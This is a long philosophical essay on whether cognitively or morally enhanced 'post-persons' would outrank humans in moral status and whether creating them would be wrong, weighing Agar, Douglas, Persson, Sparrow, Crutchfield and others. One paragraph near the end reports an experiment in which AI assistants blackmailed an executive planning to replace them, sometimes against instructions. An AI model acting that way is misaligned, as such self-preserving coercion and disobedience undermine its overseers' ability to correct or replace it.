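We could still have some reason to trust them. Suppose post-persons often pointed out moral considerations we had missed, and we could see that they were right once they explained them. We might then reasonably give weight to their opinion on a question where we couldn't follow the explanation. The amount of weight would depend on their record in cases where they had nothing to gain.

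But there are no post-persons yet, so we have no testimony from them to defer to. In his reply, Agar says that mere persons can infer a higher status only indirectly, from the predicted judgements of beings without our limits. We make that prediction ourselves, by looking at rocks, sheep and persons. A man who is sure that a doctor would say he has gout can't cite the doctor's authority if he hasn't seen one. Likewise, deferring to the predicted judgements of post-persons currently adds nothing to the evidence for a fourth level.

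### How likely is a fourth level?

Agar calls a higher status likely but doesn't give a probability. One way to estimate it is to use a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for repeated trials. If something has happened on all *n* occasions so far, the probability that it will happen next time is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

| What we count as a case | Cases | Probability of another |
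|---|---|---|
| Levels of status | 3 | 80% |
| Rises from one level to the next | 2 | 75% |
| Rises between beings that both count morally | 1 | 67% |
| Nothing | 0 | 50% |

The bottom row shows that most of the apparent support comes from the rule itself, which gives a new level a 50% chance before we have looked at any cases. The rule also assumes that the cases are alike, like balls drawn from the same bag, but the levels of moral status aren't. The 80% figure would therefore be worth very little as an estimate.

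Gray thinks the argument doesn't establish that higher statuses exist but justifies taking the idea seriously, partly because it would be very convenient for us if persons happened to be at the top. Buchanan's account makes this less of a coincidence, because his top group is the beings who can give and ask for reasons, and only they can wonder who has the highest status.

So the induction gives us no definite probability. It might make someone who was certain that no higher status is possible a little less certain, but it gives someone who thought the chance was one in ten no good reason to raise it to one in two. Agar thinks even a moderate probability would be enough to support his practical conclusion that we should avoid creating post-persons, but his induction doesn't show that the probability is that high.

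## Would it be wrong to create beings whose claims outrank ours?

Agar thinks we should not risk creating post-persons. He worries that they would be "morally needy", with claims that come before ours, though he doesn't expect them to be cruel. Parents who can barely feed three children may sensibly decide not to have a fourth. If they have one, they must divide the food four ways, and the baby isn't to blame for being hungry. But they neglect nobody by not conceiving it. Agar thinks we are in a similar position, and can avoid owing post-persons anything by not creating them.

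His case has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Enough cognitive enhancement would probably produce post-persons.
2. Post-persons would be entitled to sacrifice mere persons to gain significant benefits for themselves.
3. They would have many opportunities to do so, and mere persons would probably suffer serious harm as a result.
4. Mere persons would not get enough in return to make up for this harm, and neither would the benefits to post-persons.
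5. Nobody has a duty to create post-persons.
6. So it would be wrong to create them, or even to take a moderate risk of doing so.

The known levels of moral status only slightly support the first premise, but someone might accept it for other reasons, and the later steps raise separate questions.

Agar assumes that post-persons would treat mere persons exactly as they deserve. This seems to help his opponents, but he wants to show that we would lose out even then. Sparrow thinks it matters more whether post-persons really would treat us that way. Agar compares such treatment to rationing food after global warming ruins much of the world's farmland. If officials share out the remaining food by perfectly fair rules, people who starve have no complaint against the officials, but they can complain about whoever burned the coal. Likewise, a mere person whom post-persons justly sacrificed could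 complain only about the earlier decision to create post-persons.

### Emergencies and opportunities

McMahan had considered only supreme emergencies, such as a nuclear reactor that will destroy a town unless a few of its workers die. In a society with both post-persons and mere persons, mere persons would be more likely to be sacrificed, because killing post-persons would be harder to justify. Agar doesn't think this would be so bad if such emergencies stayed rare. Mere persons might feel that the science and wealth post-persons produced made up for the added risk.

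He worries much more about what he calls supreme opportunities, in which someone could gain a great benefit by sacrificing a being that counts morally. People rarely face a reactor about to explode, but they routinely seek benefits at the expense of animals. We eat animals because they are tasty and nutritious, and researchers perform painful and lethal experiments on monkeys to learn about human diseases. We allow these experiments, though we ask the researchers to have a serious purpose and to minimize suffering.

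Strict rules limit what researchers may do to human subjects, and Agar thinks these rules are right even where looser ones would bring great benefits. He concludes that it may sometimes be permissible to sacrifice persons in an emergency, but never merely to benefit other persons.

The distinction between emergencies and opportunities is less clear than this suggests. A cure for a fatal disease benefits the patients, but it also prevents their deaths, just as shutting down the reactor saves the townspeople. If it is wrong to kill one unwilling patient to find a cure that will save thousands, the reason can't simply be that a cure is a benefit. It may matter more that the researchers would be using the patient's body, or that nobody can be sure the experiment will work. But Agar can rely on the more modest observation that researchers may do things to a monkey for our sake that they may not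 do to one of us.

### Why nobody may sacrifice us now

Agar's argument depends on why persons have this protection. He considers two explanations: that persons can reason about what to do, and that nobody else involved has a higher moral status than they do.

On the first explanation, we would keep our protection if post-persons were created, because we would still be able to reason. On the second, we would lose it through what Agar calls "moral demotion", even though nothing about us had changed, just as the tallest person in a room stops being the tallest when someone taller walks in.

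He prefers the second explanation because of how we treat beings of lower status. We feed carrots to rabbits and use rhesus monkeys to look for treatments for human diseases. In both cases, the gap in status seems to permit sacrificing the lower being to benefit the higher one. He infers that a similar gap would permit sacrificing us to benefit post-persons.

But both explanations fit these cases. Carrots and monkeys rank below the beings that benefit, and they also lack practical reason. Someone who thinks practical reason is what protects us would also expect us to accept feeding carrots to rabbits and experimenting on monkeys, so our acceptance doesn't support Agar's explanation over theirs.

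To tell the explanations apart, we need a case in which the highest-status beings affected can't reason. Suppose a vet could develop a vaccine for thousands of wild monkeys by infecting ten of them, several of which would die. Many people who accept some animal experiments would accept this one. But only monkeys are affected, so none of those affected ranks above the monkeys that die. If having the highest status were enough to protect a being, the vet's experiment would be as wrong as a lethal experiment on people for the benefit of other people.

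Agar says that even if post-persons existed, it would be a serious mistake to sacrifice one mere person for another's benefit in situations involving only mere persons and beings of equal or lower status. He therefore can't consistently say that monkeys lack protection because humans exist and only beings with the highest status anywhere are protected. On that view, the existence of post-persons would remove our protection even from one another.

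He could still combine the explanations. Perhaps a being is safe from this kind of sacrifice only if it can reason and nobody involved outranks it. This rule fits every case so far, including the vaccine, but we can't test it against experience because we have never met anyone who outranks a being that can reason. The induction therefore can't show whether beings that can reason would still be safe if others outranked them. To answer that, we have to ask why practical reason would protect anyone.

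On Buchanan's account, we owe persons reasons for what we do to them because they can understand and dispute those reasons. That doesn't obviously change when someone cleverer arrives. Agar acknowledges that Kant's view that persons have incomparable value gives the first explanation some support. He replies that we could keep all of Kant's conclusions about the situations that most interested Kant and revise his view only where post-persons are involved. That position is consistent, but Agar's reply doesn't show that we should make the revision.

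### Does a lower status license sacrifice?

A lower status may also not permit as much as Agar assumes, even among the beings we know. McMahan observes that most people would allow a surgeon to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human adult, but that nobody in our society suggests doing the same to a human whose mental capacities are no higher than the chimpanzee's. He thinks no one has yet reconciled these beliefs.

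If they are both right, something other than mental capacity can protect a being from sacrifice, and it might protect us from post-persons. If they aren't, we could reconcile them by giving animals more protection, which McMahan favours to some extent. He says that Americans slaughter billions of animals a year because meals with meat give more pleasure than meals without it, a difference he considers trivial. Agar's precedents are things that "we find acceptable", and if we are wrong about the monkeys, the only one left is feeding carrots to rabbits. We can learn very little from that about what one conscious being may do to another, because carrots feel nothing.

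Hauskeller treats moral status as mostly shorthand for a difference in capacities. On this view, breaking a rock is acceptable because the rock can't feel, whatever its rank. A being who could feel and plan could still suffer and lose its future, however many others ranked above it. Hauskeller concludes that creating post-persons wouldn't be wrong even if they did have a higher status. His account of status alone doesn't prove this, since a post-person's greater capacities might still give it stronger claims than ours. But he is right that to justify a particular sacrifice, we would need to know what those capacities are and how they bear on it, not just that post-persons outrank us.

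### What they would want us for

Even if post-persons had a right to sacrifice us, they might rarely use it. Douglas suggested to Agar that if post-persons ranked only a little above us, the difference might matter only in supreme emergencies. Agar replies that the gaps we know of, between rocks and sheep and between sheep and persons, greatly affect how we may treat them. He adds that weak thresholds tend to separate broad groups. For example, an introductory Spanish class teaches very different material from an intermediate one, even though the best introductory student may know almost as much as the weakest intermediate student.

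The school can justify this because it has to put each student somewhere. It is harder to accept when it allows one being to kill another. The least able post-person and the most able mere person might be nearly indistinguishable, yet the post-person could experiment on the mere person. If that seems absurd, we have reason to think either that the protections would differ only slightly near the boundary or that no such boundary exists.

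Agar suggests several uses that post-persons might have for us. Researchers study monkeys because they are related to us, and post-persons who had developed from human beings might find us ideal for studying their diseases. They might also discover uses for us that we can't imagine, just as we have found uses for things that apes ignore. Agar also mentions Kurzweil's prediction that enhanced minds will turn all matter and energy into a means of thinking, which could include the matter in our bodies.

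The last suggestion fits badly with Agar's assumption that post-persons will be just. The bodies of 8 billion people, at an average of 60 kilograms each, make up less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. Killing us to add that matter to their computers would bring post-persons almost no benefit, so it wouldn't be a supreme opportunity. They would gain much more from the land and energy we use, and a just being might have to consider whether we could live well with less of both.

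Parker Crutchfield, in *Engendering Moral Post-persons*, points out that something can be permissible without being likely. If post-persons were entitled to sacrifice us but never wanted to, their existence might do us no harm. He thinks people who became post-persons through moral enhancement would put others' interests first. This is a good reason to distinguish what post-persons could rightly do from what they would do. But Agar discusses a different route to post-personhood, in which people become better at reasoning and may or may not become more generous.

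### Could they make it up to us?

In his reply to Agar, Douglas calls the loss of protection a "meta-harm", the harm of becoming more liable to harm. Someone could suffer it without entering a laboratory. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (Douglas 2015) gives a political example. People commonly think that adults may set up democratic institutions that children can't take part in, and enhanced beings might similarly be entitled to replace our institutions with ones too complicated for us.

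Douglas counts a harm to someone as compensated if they receive enough benefits to be no worse off overall. Agar doubts that we would be compensated in this way. Rhesus monkeys contribute a great deal to research on Parkinson's disease, but we would be outraged if a doctor put one ahead of a human patient on a waiting list for treatment. We would also object if builders used new techniques to make sheep pens more stimulating before they improved the homes of people in need. So moral status seems to protect a being from harm better than it secures benefits for it. Agar thinks that post-persons would probably attend to us only after meeting all their own needs, and that our best hope would be a world with enough for everybody.

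People do not always put human needs first, though. A woman may pay for an expensive operation on her dog while many people lack basic medicine, and most of us don't think she acts wrongly. If post-persons were fond of us, they might likewise be free to help us before meeting all their own needs. Agar could reply that dogs do well only when someone happens to love them, and that our welfare would be precarious if it depended on post-persons' affection.

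Douglas makes a more damaging objection. Monkeys are probably worse off because humans exist, but humans often mistreat animals, and Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat us. So the right comparison is with a world where humans treat animals only in ways they can justify. In that world, humans might have to compensate any monkey they harmed. If so, monkeys might be no worse off for living alongside humans, and we might be no worse off for living alongside post-persons.

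Agar has a partial answer, because he thinks doctors would be right to treat humans on the waiting list first, not just that they do. But we could owe a monkey something without owing it that treatment. After an experiment, its keepers could give it a spacious enclosure and companions for the rest of its life, which would take little away from any patient.

This would do nothing for a monkey that died in the experiment. A mere person whose life post-persons sacrificed would be worse off overall unless they had greatly improved that life beforehand. They could more easily improve everyone's prospects. Persson suggests in his commentary, quoted in *Dangerous*, Catholic Exchange's report on the debate, that mere persons would benefit in the long run from morally wiser companions "who can help them avoid catastrophe". If post-persons reduced our chance of dying in a global catastrophe from 10%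 to 1% but sacrificed 2% of us, each of us would be much more likely to survive. Those sacrificed might still be worse off than if post-persons had never existed, but nobody would know who they were before the choice was made, so everybody would have had a selfish reason to agree.

### Bad for us, or bad overall?

Persson also objects that Agar is biased towards mere persons. Even if post-persons left us worse off, that would show only that their existence was bad for us. To show that it was bad overall, Agar would have to show that their benefits didn't morally outweigh our losses, and Persson can't see that he does. Agar says the benefits wouldn't make up for the losses, but he mostly compares mere persons' prospects with and without post-persons, so Persson's complaint is reasonable.

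Douglas asks us to imagine a world with all of today's sentient animals except persons. A godlike observer has to decide whether to add persons, who will often have rich and fulfilling lives but will make the other animals' lives worse. Douglas thinks it is far from clear that adding them would be wrong. If it would not be wrong, the value of post-persons' lives might also justify creating them at our expense, because it would outweigh the harm to us even though we would not be compensated.

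As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 mere persons have lives worth 80 points each. If post-persons come into existence, sacrifices will reduce the average mere person's life to 60 points, while each post-person's life will be worth 400. In the first two rows below, new beings join the population. In the third, 100 of the original 1,000 people become post-persons.

| What happens | Loss to mere persons | Gain to post-persons | Overall change |
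|---|---|---|---|
| 40 new post-persons | 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 | 40 × 400 = 16,000 | −4,000 |
| 100 new post-persons | 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 | 100 × 400 = 40,000 | +20,000 |
| 100 people become post-persons | 900 × 20 = 18,000 | 100 × 320 = 32,000 | +14,000 |

If we simply add up the points, the well-being of new post-persons outweighs our losses once there are more than 50 of them. If each point of a post-person's well-being counted double because of its higher status, 26 would be enough.

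Someone who rejects adding gains and losses across different lives will not be persuaded. Nobody lives a life worth 40,000 points. A thousand people would lose 20 points each on average, but if we don't create the post-persons, nobody misses out on 400. Creating twice as many post-persons would double the total gain without restoring what any mere person had lost. Douglas's godlike observer would have to count lives that have not yet begun, and philosophers disagree about whether we have any reason to create people because their lives would be good.

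The third row is harder to dismiss. Douglas points out that if people remained the same individuals when they became post-persons, they would benefit from the change, not least because they would be less liable to sacrifice. In the example, each of them gains 320 points. If we forbid the enhancement, each of these existing people misses out on that gain, which is far more than the average mere person would have lost. So someone who compares people one at a time, without adding up their gains and losses, could still favour allowing it.

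In *We must not create beings with moral standing superior to our own*, Agar (2013) answers an objection by Persson to Agar's book *Humanity's End*. He says that significant benefits for the enhanced "won't morally compensate for the victimisation of the unenhanced worst off". This suggests he would give special weight to whoever ends up with the least. If the worst off always took priority, we would have to reject all three changes in the table, since each leaves mere persons with 60 points instead of 80. But we would also have to reject the enhancement if each of the 900 lost only one point and the others gained thousands, which seems much too strict.

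A more moderate priority would again let large enough benefits outweigh the losses. If each point that mere persons lost counted three times, creating 100 new post-persons would no longer be worthwhile, but creating 200 would. Agar can avoid this by saying that being killed for someone else's benefit is especially bad and shouldn't be treated as a loss of points at all, and most people would agree. However, he has assumed that post-persons would be entitled to kill us for their benefit, so he can't say that they would be violating our rights. "Victimisation" fits his argument best if it refers to what the creators of post-persons do to everyone else.

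Mere persons might not be the worst off. Animals already have much less protection than we do, and would still have less after post-persons arrived. Persson leaves animals out for simplicity, but anyone who appeals to the worst off needs a reason to consider only persons.

In earlier work, Douglas argued that enhancement needn't make the overall distribution of immunity to harm worse, even if unenhanced people ended up with less of it. If almost everyone became a post-person, for example, many people would become safer and only a few would become less safe. This might raise the average level of protection while widening the gap between post-persons and those who had declined enhancement, so whether it was an improvement would depend on how we judged distributions. Those who declined would still have lost some protection, even if most other people were safer.

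### Harm without wrongdoing

Persson's earlier objection to *Humanity's End* would also apply to Agar's orderly transition. *Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?* argues that a harm morally enhanced people would do us gives us a reason to prevent their existence only if that harm would be morally impermissible. Since they would be unlikely to harm us impermissibly, we would have no such reason. If this is right, Agar defeats his own argument by assuming that post-persons will treat us exactly as we deserve.

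We often have reason to prevent harms even when it would be permissible to inflict them. Suppose a camper carelessly starts a forest fire, and firefighters demolish a farmhouse to stop it spreading to a village. The firefighters do nothing wrong, but the farmer has lost her house and has a strong complaint against the camper. The risk of that loss was one of the camper's reasons to be careful. In Agar's argument, post-persons are like the firefighters, and their creators are like the camper. This doesn't show that creating post-persons would be wrong, because their creators might have better reasons than the camper did.

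Vojin Rakić reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Agar. He argues that we have a moral duty to create morally enhanced post-persons. He thinks that they would be unlikely to destroy us, but that if they decided to, their decision would necessarily be morally superior to our wish to go on existing.

It is hard to see why it would be. A person can be much better than the rest of us and still make a terrible mistake, so post-persons' general moral superiority wouldn't guarantee that they were right to destroy us. Even if they were right, that would hardly be a reason to create them. Similarly, we might accept that the firefighters should demolish the farmhouse without thinking that anyone had a duty to start the fire.

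### How much risk is too much?

Agar doesn't claim to be certain that post-persons are possible or that they would harm us. He compares his argument with the case for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Emissions come from industries that provide jobs and profits, and the worst effects of warming aren't certain, but he thinks those effects would be bad enough to justify cuts. He thinks the consequences of creating post-persons would also be so bad that, if they are even moderately probable, it would be wrong not to try to prevent them.

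The comparison is helpful because it shows that we needn't wait for proof. But climate scientists can measure atmospheric gases and check their models against temperatures, whereas Agar's forecast depends on several philosophical and practical claims that nobody can yet test like this. Suppose we gave a 50% chance to each of four claims, assuming that the ones before it were true: that enhancement would produce post-persons, that they would be entitled to sacrifice us for benefits, that they would often do so, and that we would get too little in return. The chance that all four were true would be about 6%. That might still be too high if the harm were terrible enough, but it is much lower than "moderate" suggests.

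We also have to consider the risks of stopping. Douglas discusses a strong precautionary principle that forbids any policy with a serious risk, whatever its benefits. He rejects it because the alternatives may be risky too, and a principle that rules out every option can't help us choose one. Without enhancement, people might fail to deal with problems such as climate change in time, and if governments discouraged it, some people might pursue it secretly and without proper safeguards. If we instead gave risks more weight than benefits, large enough benefits might still justify going ahead. But Douglas is writing about biological enhancement in general, and much of it would carry no risk of creating post-persons. So Agar could accept a good deal of it and oppose only the most radical kinds.

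Wasserman doubts that creating beings would be wrong merely because their needs were demanding, and he thinks Agar concentrates too much on the worst case. "Like a reluctant parent, Agar accentuates the negative," he writes (quoted in Catholic Exchange). Ordinary parents don't know how much a child will demand of them either, and they usually have good reasons to hope for more than burdens. But parents who have a second child don't normally put the first at risk of lethal experiments. If there were a real chance of that, we would expect them to be reluctant, and we would want them to find out much more before going ahead.

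In practice, it would be hard to know what to forbid. Agar wants us to avoid any degree of cognitive enhancement that risks producing post-persons, but he also thinks that mere persons can't properly describe what would make someone a post-person. A drug that helped a tired surgeon concentrate for another hour would be safe, because it would leave her well within the present human range. Once people had gone beyond that range, nobody could tell which further improvement would turn them into post-persons.

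## Would superior beings treat us well?

Agar asked what post-persons would be entitled to do to us, but Sparrow thinks what they would actually do matters more. Suppose a landlord evicts one tenant for not paying rent and another because he dislikes her. Anyone thinking of renting from him would want to know about the second eviction, even though he had no right to do it.

Sparrow bases his prediction on how we treat beings that we think count for less than we do. Most people agree that a pig's suffering matters and that nobody should cause it without a good reason, but we cause a great deal of it to make bacon slightly cheaper. Sparrow says that human beings abuse animals "to a grotesque degree". If post-persons treated us the same way, they would be acting wrongly by their own standards, but those standards would protect us about as little as ours protect pigs.

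Sparrow finds our treatment of other primates even more worrying. We exploit them although some have as good a claim to be persons as many human beings, and we put human infants ahead of them although the infants can do less. He concludes that people in practice protect "human beings", whatever philosophers say about persons. Post-persons might likewise protect only their own kind, even if Buchanan is right that everyone who can give and ask for reasons has the same moral status.

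Sparrow also suggests that mistreating those of lower status, or at least everyone knowing that they can be mistreated, helps to mark out those of higher status. This fits some human hierarchies well, since a rule that makes one group step off the pavement for another does little except show who ranks where. But it is a weaker explanation of farming. If people ate pork partly to feel superior to pigs, we might expect them to take more interest in slaughterhouses, which most prefer not to think about. The low price of meat explains how pigs are treated without any theory of rank, and people may favour babies simply because they love them.

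### Saddles and spurs

Ten years before Sparrow, Fukuyama described a political route to a similar result. In a talk on his book *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he predicted that elites would be first to buy genetic improvements for their children. Rich families already pass on money and connections, but a clever poor child can sometimes overtake a dull rich one. If the rich could also buy talent, this would happen less often, and the gap between rich and poor might widen with each generation.

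Fukuyama thinks this would threaten equal rights as well as equal incomes, because he believes political equality rests on the observation that people everywhere are much alike. In 1776 American law denied political rights to women and Black people, and many white men justified this by saying that these groups lacked the necessary intelligence or character. Reformers could reply that the claim was false. Near the end of his life, Thomas Jefferson wrote that most people had not been born with saddles on their backs, nor a favoured few "booted and spurred" to ride them. In the book's first chapter, Fukuyama asks what will happen to political rights when we can breed people of both kinds.

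Jefferson enslaved hundreds of people, which shows that domination doesn't require a real difference in ability. But a real difference would deprive the dominated of one of their best arguments, that no such difference exists. Fukuyama's fear is therefore reasonable as a prediction. It is less convincing as an account of what rights people would deserve because, as Bostrom pointed out, equality before the law doesn't require equal ability.

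Fukuyama's magazine article *Transhumanism* (2004) adds that people might feel forced to accept enhancement: "If some move ahead, can anyone afford not to follow?" A mother who disliked enhancement might still pay for her child's treatment if every other child in the class had had it. Most parents in poor countries could not afford it.

### Squeezed out

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, became alarmed about the future after he met Kurzweil in 1998. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he describes several ways people could be displaced, most of which could happen without anyone looking down on us.

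Joy worried most about self-replication. A bomb goes off once, but a machine or engineered organism that can copy itself may spread much further than its maker intended. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas Joy expected that a small group would be able to misuse genetics, robotics or nanotechnology with little more than knowledge.

Joy also feared that we would come to depend on machines. Kurzweil had reprinted a passage about this, and Joy was shocked to find that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski's crimes murderous and insane but saw some merit in the passage. In it, Kaczynski predicts that people will leave more and more decisions to machines because machines will make better ones. Eventually nobody will understand the system well enough to run it, and switching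 it off would amount to suicide.

The third danger is competition, which Joy illustrates with an example from Moravec's *Robot*. When a land bridge joined the Americas, mammals from the north displaced nearly all the marsupials of South America. Moravec thought that in a completely free market, robot companies competing for land and energy would similarly drive prices beyond what people could pay. He thought taxes on the companies could delay this, perhaps for a long time.

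The northern mammals had no opinion about the moral status of marsupials. Their example is more troubling than Sparrow's in one respect, because it suggests that kindness might not be enough to save us. A robot company that left good farmland for people to live on would have higher costs than a rival that built on it, and might go out of business. To protect us, benevolent machines would need to agree on rules that ruthless machines also had to follow.

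Fukuyama thinks threats of the kind Joy describes are the easiest to deal with because they are so obvious. People who know a machine is likely to kill them will try to stop it. This is a fair reply about runaway replicators, but dependence on machines would be less obvious because it would arrive as a series of conveniences. Joy's friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, told him that the changes would come gradually and we would get used to them. He may be right, but people can also get used to a bad situation.

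### Is our record with animals a fair sample?

Our treatment of animals has improved in some ways. Britain's Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and many countries have since passed much broader ones. In 2015 the US National Institutes of Health announced that it would stop supporting biomedical research on chimpanzees. Someone could argue that people become more considerate as they become richer and better informed, and that post-persons would be more considerate still.

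But the harm has grown as well. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, mostly chickens. That is roughly ten times as many as in the early 1960s, while the human population has less than tripled. Few laboratories still needed chimpanzees, so sparing them required little sacrifice, but billions of people want cheap chicken. This suggests that how well post-persons treated us would depend a good deal on what they had to give up to do so. Even mild concern might be enough if we needed only a little of what they had, but it might not be if our cities stood on land they badly wanted.

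We also differ from chickens in that we can object to how we are treated. People who escaped slavery wrote books and gave speeches that helped turn others against it. We could plead with post-persons in the same way, unless Sparrow is right that they might hardly recognise our complaints as moral claims. But slavery lasted for centuries even though its victims could speak, so this advantage is easy to overrate.

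A more basic difficulty is that all the evidence comes from one species. Humans have often abused their great power over other animals, but we can't tell how much of that abuse comes from having power and how much from being human. Enhanced people would start with something like our psychology, so our record is better evidence about them than about machines, which might lack both our cruelty and our pity.

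### The sewer inspector

Crutchfield thinks that if moral enhancement is what raises someone's status, we should predict how post-persons would behave by looking at the best human beings. He thinks Agar and those who share his fears have the wrong people in mind. He borrows the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's account of moral exemplars, the people we still admire after careful reflection. Zagzebski holds that we admire concern for others as a motive more than self-interest.

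One of her examples is Leopold Socha, a sewer inspector and former thief in Nazi-occupied Lvov. In 1943 he found a group of Jews hiding in the sewers. At first he took money for helping them, but he soon came to see saving them as his mission. For more than a year he risked his life to bring them food, medicine and Sabbath candles. When they could come out, he had furnished homes ready for them.

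Crutchfield argues that moral post-persons would be at least as good as Socha, because otherwise they wouldn't be moral post-persons. When their interests conflicted with ours, they would put ours first. They would also be better than we are at preventing disasters such as catastrophic climate change. Since we have reason to pursue our own interests, we have a selfish reason to create them.

This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that superior beings must be selfish. But much of the reassurance comes from the definition. People who had taken a moral enhancement would behave like Socha only if it had worked, and we can't learn from the definition whether it had.

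We can also be wrong about who the exemplars are. Crutchfield's other example from Zagzebski is Jean Vanier, who founded the L'Arche communities, where volunteers live with people who have intellectual disabilities. In 2020 L'Arche published an inquiry's finding that Vanier had manipulative sexual relationships with at least six women. Crutchfield's general reply to such problems is that if we have misjudged what makes people morally good, we need moral post-persons all the more, to correct us. That may be so, but if we know less about goodness than we thought, we should also be less confident that very good beings would put us first.

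An unselfish person still has to choose whose interests to put first. Agar feared that post-persons would use us in medical research. A researcher who experiments on monkeys may have given up a much better salary because she can't bear to see children die of a disease, and a post-person as selfless as Socha might experiment on us to help sick post-persons. Whether it would do so depends on how it weighed our interests against theirs, but Crutchfield's argument is mainly about how it would weigh our interests against its own.

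He considers whether post-persons might care only about those who share their status. He replies that concern widens as status rises, since humans look after a wider range of creatures than chimpanzees do, and chimpanzees perhaps a wider range than dogs. This is true, but the power to do harm has grown too, and humans, unlike chimpanzees, have built both animal hospitals and battery farms.

### Acting on what they believe

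Rakić (2015), in *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*, also makes moral improvement a condition of creating post-persons. Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, think this improvement would involve doing what we know we should, which most of us sometimes fail to do. They argue that a being that always acted on its moral beliefs would differ from us in kind and would therefore have a higher status.

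They give two reasons for Rakić's view that such beings would be unlikely to destroy us. Post-persons would presumably feel a duty not to harm the people who made their existence possible. And if even we have moral inhibitions about wiping out species of lower status, morally better beings should have stronger ones.

Our inhibitions haven't stopped us from wiping out many species, usually as a side effect of something else, such as clearing forests. Survival of the species is also a very low standard for good treatment, since chickens are in no danger of extinction even though we treat many of them badly.

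People who act on their beliefs aren't always safer to live with, either. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to report his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and feels guilty because he can't bring himself to do it. If Huck always acted on his moral beliefs, he would have turned Jim in. Rakić and Ćirković can answer that they expect post-persons to have a better moral understanding than Huck. But strength of will makes bad beliefs more dangerous as well as making good ones more useful, so it matters a great deal that the enhancement improves both will and moral understanding.

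### Living among the virtuous

Even if the beings turned out as well as Crutchfield hopes, ordinary people might lose something. Alfred Archer argues this in *Moral Enhancement and Those Left Behind* (2016), replying to Douglas's claim that moral enhancement, unlike other kinds, tends to benefit those who don't have it. Archer agrees that the unenhanced would suffer fewer crimes and receive more kindness. But he thinks the standards for praise and blame depend partly on how well most people behave. Someone who gives a tenth of her income to charity seems generous now, but might seem stingy if all her neighbours gave half.

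He imagines a drug that helps people with violent tempers control them. Most of the population would gain from it. But a man with a violent temper who couldn't take the drug would be blamed more harshly for his outbursts as other people's became rarer, and he might gain little in return.

Crutchfield answers that blame also depends on what a person can do. Post-persons would be capable of so much more than we are that different standards would apply to them, and nobody would blame us for failing to meet those standards. Archer had anticipated this reply. He thinks a two-tier morality would be humiliating, because the enhanced might treat everyone else like children. It would also put the unenhanced at a disadvantage with potential employers, friends and spouses, who would prefer someone more reliable.

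Archer doesn't claim that these drawbacks are decisive, and they are small compared with the dangers that worry Sparrow. Most of us would accept some humiliation for a much lower risk of nuclear war. But being treated like children could involve more than humiliation. Crutchfield says that post-persons might intervene when we were undermining our interests while believing we were promoting them. Kaczynski's passage describes something similar, in which kindly rulers keep everyone healthy, give them wholesome hobbies and send the dissatisfied for "treatment", until people have the status of domestic animals. Rakić and Ćirković try to guard against this by requiring that moral enhancement include respect for other people's autonomy. A post-person with that respect might warn a man that he was about to ruin himself, but not stop him.

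### Cleverer or kinder?

Much of the disagreement arises because Agar is thinking of beings made cleverer, while Crutchfield and Rakić are mainly thinking of beings made morally better. Crutchfield thinks cognitive enhancement could also produce moral post-persons, but if intelligence and goals can vary independently, as Bostrom argues, we can't count on this. Everyone in the dispute could consistently agree that we should welcome a population of Sochas and fear a population of brilliant egoists. They would still have to ask which population we are more likely to get, which depends on who makes it.

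Parents have strong reasons to want a clever child, because the child will benefit, and weaker reasons to want one who would risk death for strangers. Fukuyama asks whether anyone can hold back once others move ahead. That pressure applies much more to intelligence than to kindness, since nobody falls behind when the neighbours' children become more generous. So if families could buy whatever enhancements they liked, they would probably increase their children's intelligence more than their goodness.

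Making people kinder may also be harder than it sounds. Fukuyama argues that our good traits are tied to our bad ones, so people who never felt aggressive couldn't defend themselves. Socha needed nerve and a talent for deception as well as compassion. Archer cites an experiment in which the hormone oxytocin made people more trusting, but also mentions evidence that it makes them favour their own group. Post-persons who took something like it might become kinder only to one another.

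Companies are more likely than parents to make superior machines. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported an experiment in 2025 in which AI systems worked as assistants in a fictional company. Some of them blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them, and a few did so even when their instructions forbade it. Developers and outside evaluators have since reported other cases of disobedience. These cases show that makers don't always get the behaviour they intended, which is a problem for Crutchfield's argument. But they are weak evidence about how beings of higher moral status would treat us, because nobody has shown that these systems have any moral status, and disobeying an instruction is different from judging that people count for less.

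Even a few failures could matter a great deal. Suppose a moral enhancement works on 999 people in every 1,000 and leaves the other brilliant and ruthless. If 10,000 people take it, we should expect about ten ruthless post-persons, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. The thousands of good ones might well restrain them. But if Joy is right that one person could release something that copies itself, the good ones would have to stop every attempt.

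A government could try to reach the worst people by making moral enhancement compulsory. Rakić and Ćirković reject this because they think it could lead to totalitarian rule, and that losing our freedom would itself be a serious harm to us as human beings. Crutchfield is less troubled by the loss of freedom. He thinks it would obviously be better for Socha to be compelled to save the people in the sewer than to be free and leave them there. That is hard to deny in Socha's case, where we know what the right choice was. But a government that could alter everyone's motives would also decide what counted as an improvement, and it might choose obedience. Voluntary enhancement has a weakness too. As Persson and Savulescu pointed out in 2008, the people who most need moral enhancement are the least likely to want it, so most volunteers would probably be fairly kind already.

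## Would machine successors be conscious, and could we survive as them?

A robot could treat people as well as Leopold Socha did and feel nothing. It would carry food through the sewers without fear for itself or pity for anyone, and the people in hiding would be just as well fed. But if humanity then died out and left only such robots, they might go on helping one another for a million years without anybody being glad of it.

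A being is conscious, in the sense that matters here, if there is something it is like to be that being. There is something it is like to taste coffee, but presumably nothing it is like to be a stone. If happiness is what makes a future good, a future without consciousness contains nothing good. Many philosophers also value love and friendship for their own sake, but it is unclear how much of a friendship is left when neither friend feels anything. David Chalmers (2014) writes in *Mind Uploading* that a life without consciousness would have "greatly diminished meaning and value". Bostrom applies the same thought to a whole civilisation, which he calls a "Disneyland without children". Shiller's case for artificial replacement assumes that artificial minds can be conscious.

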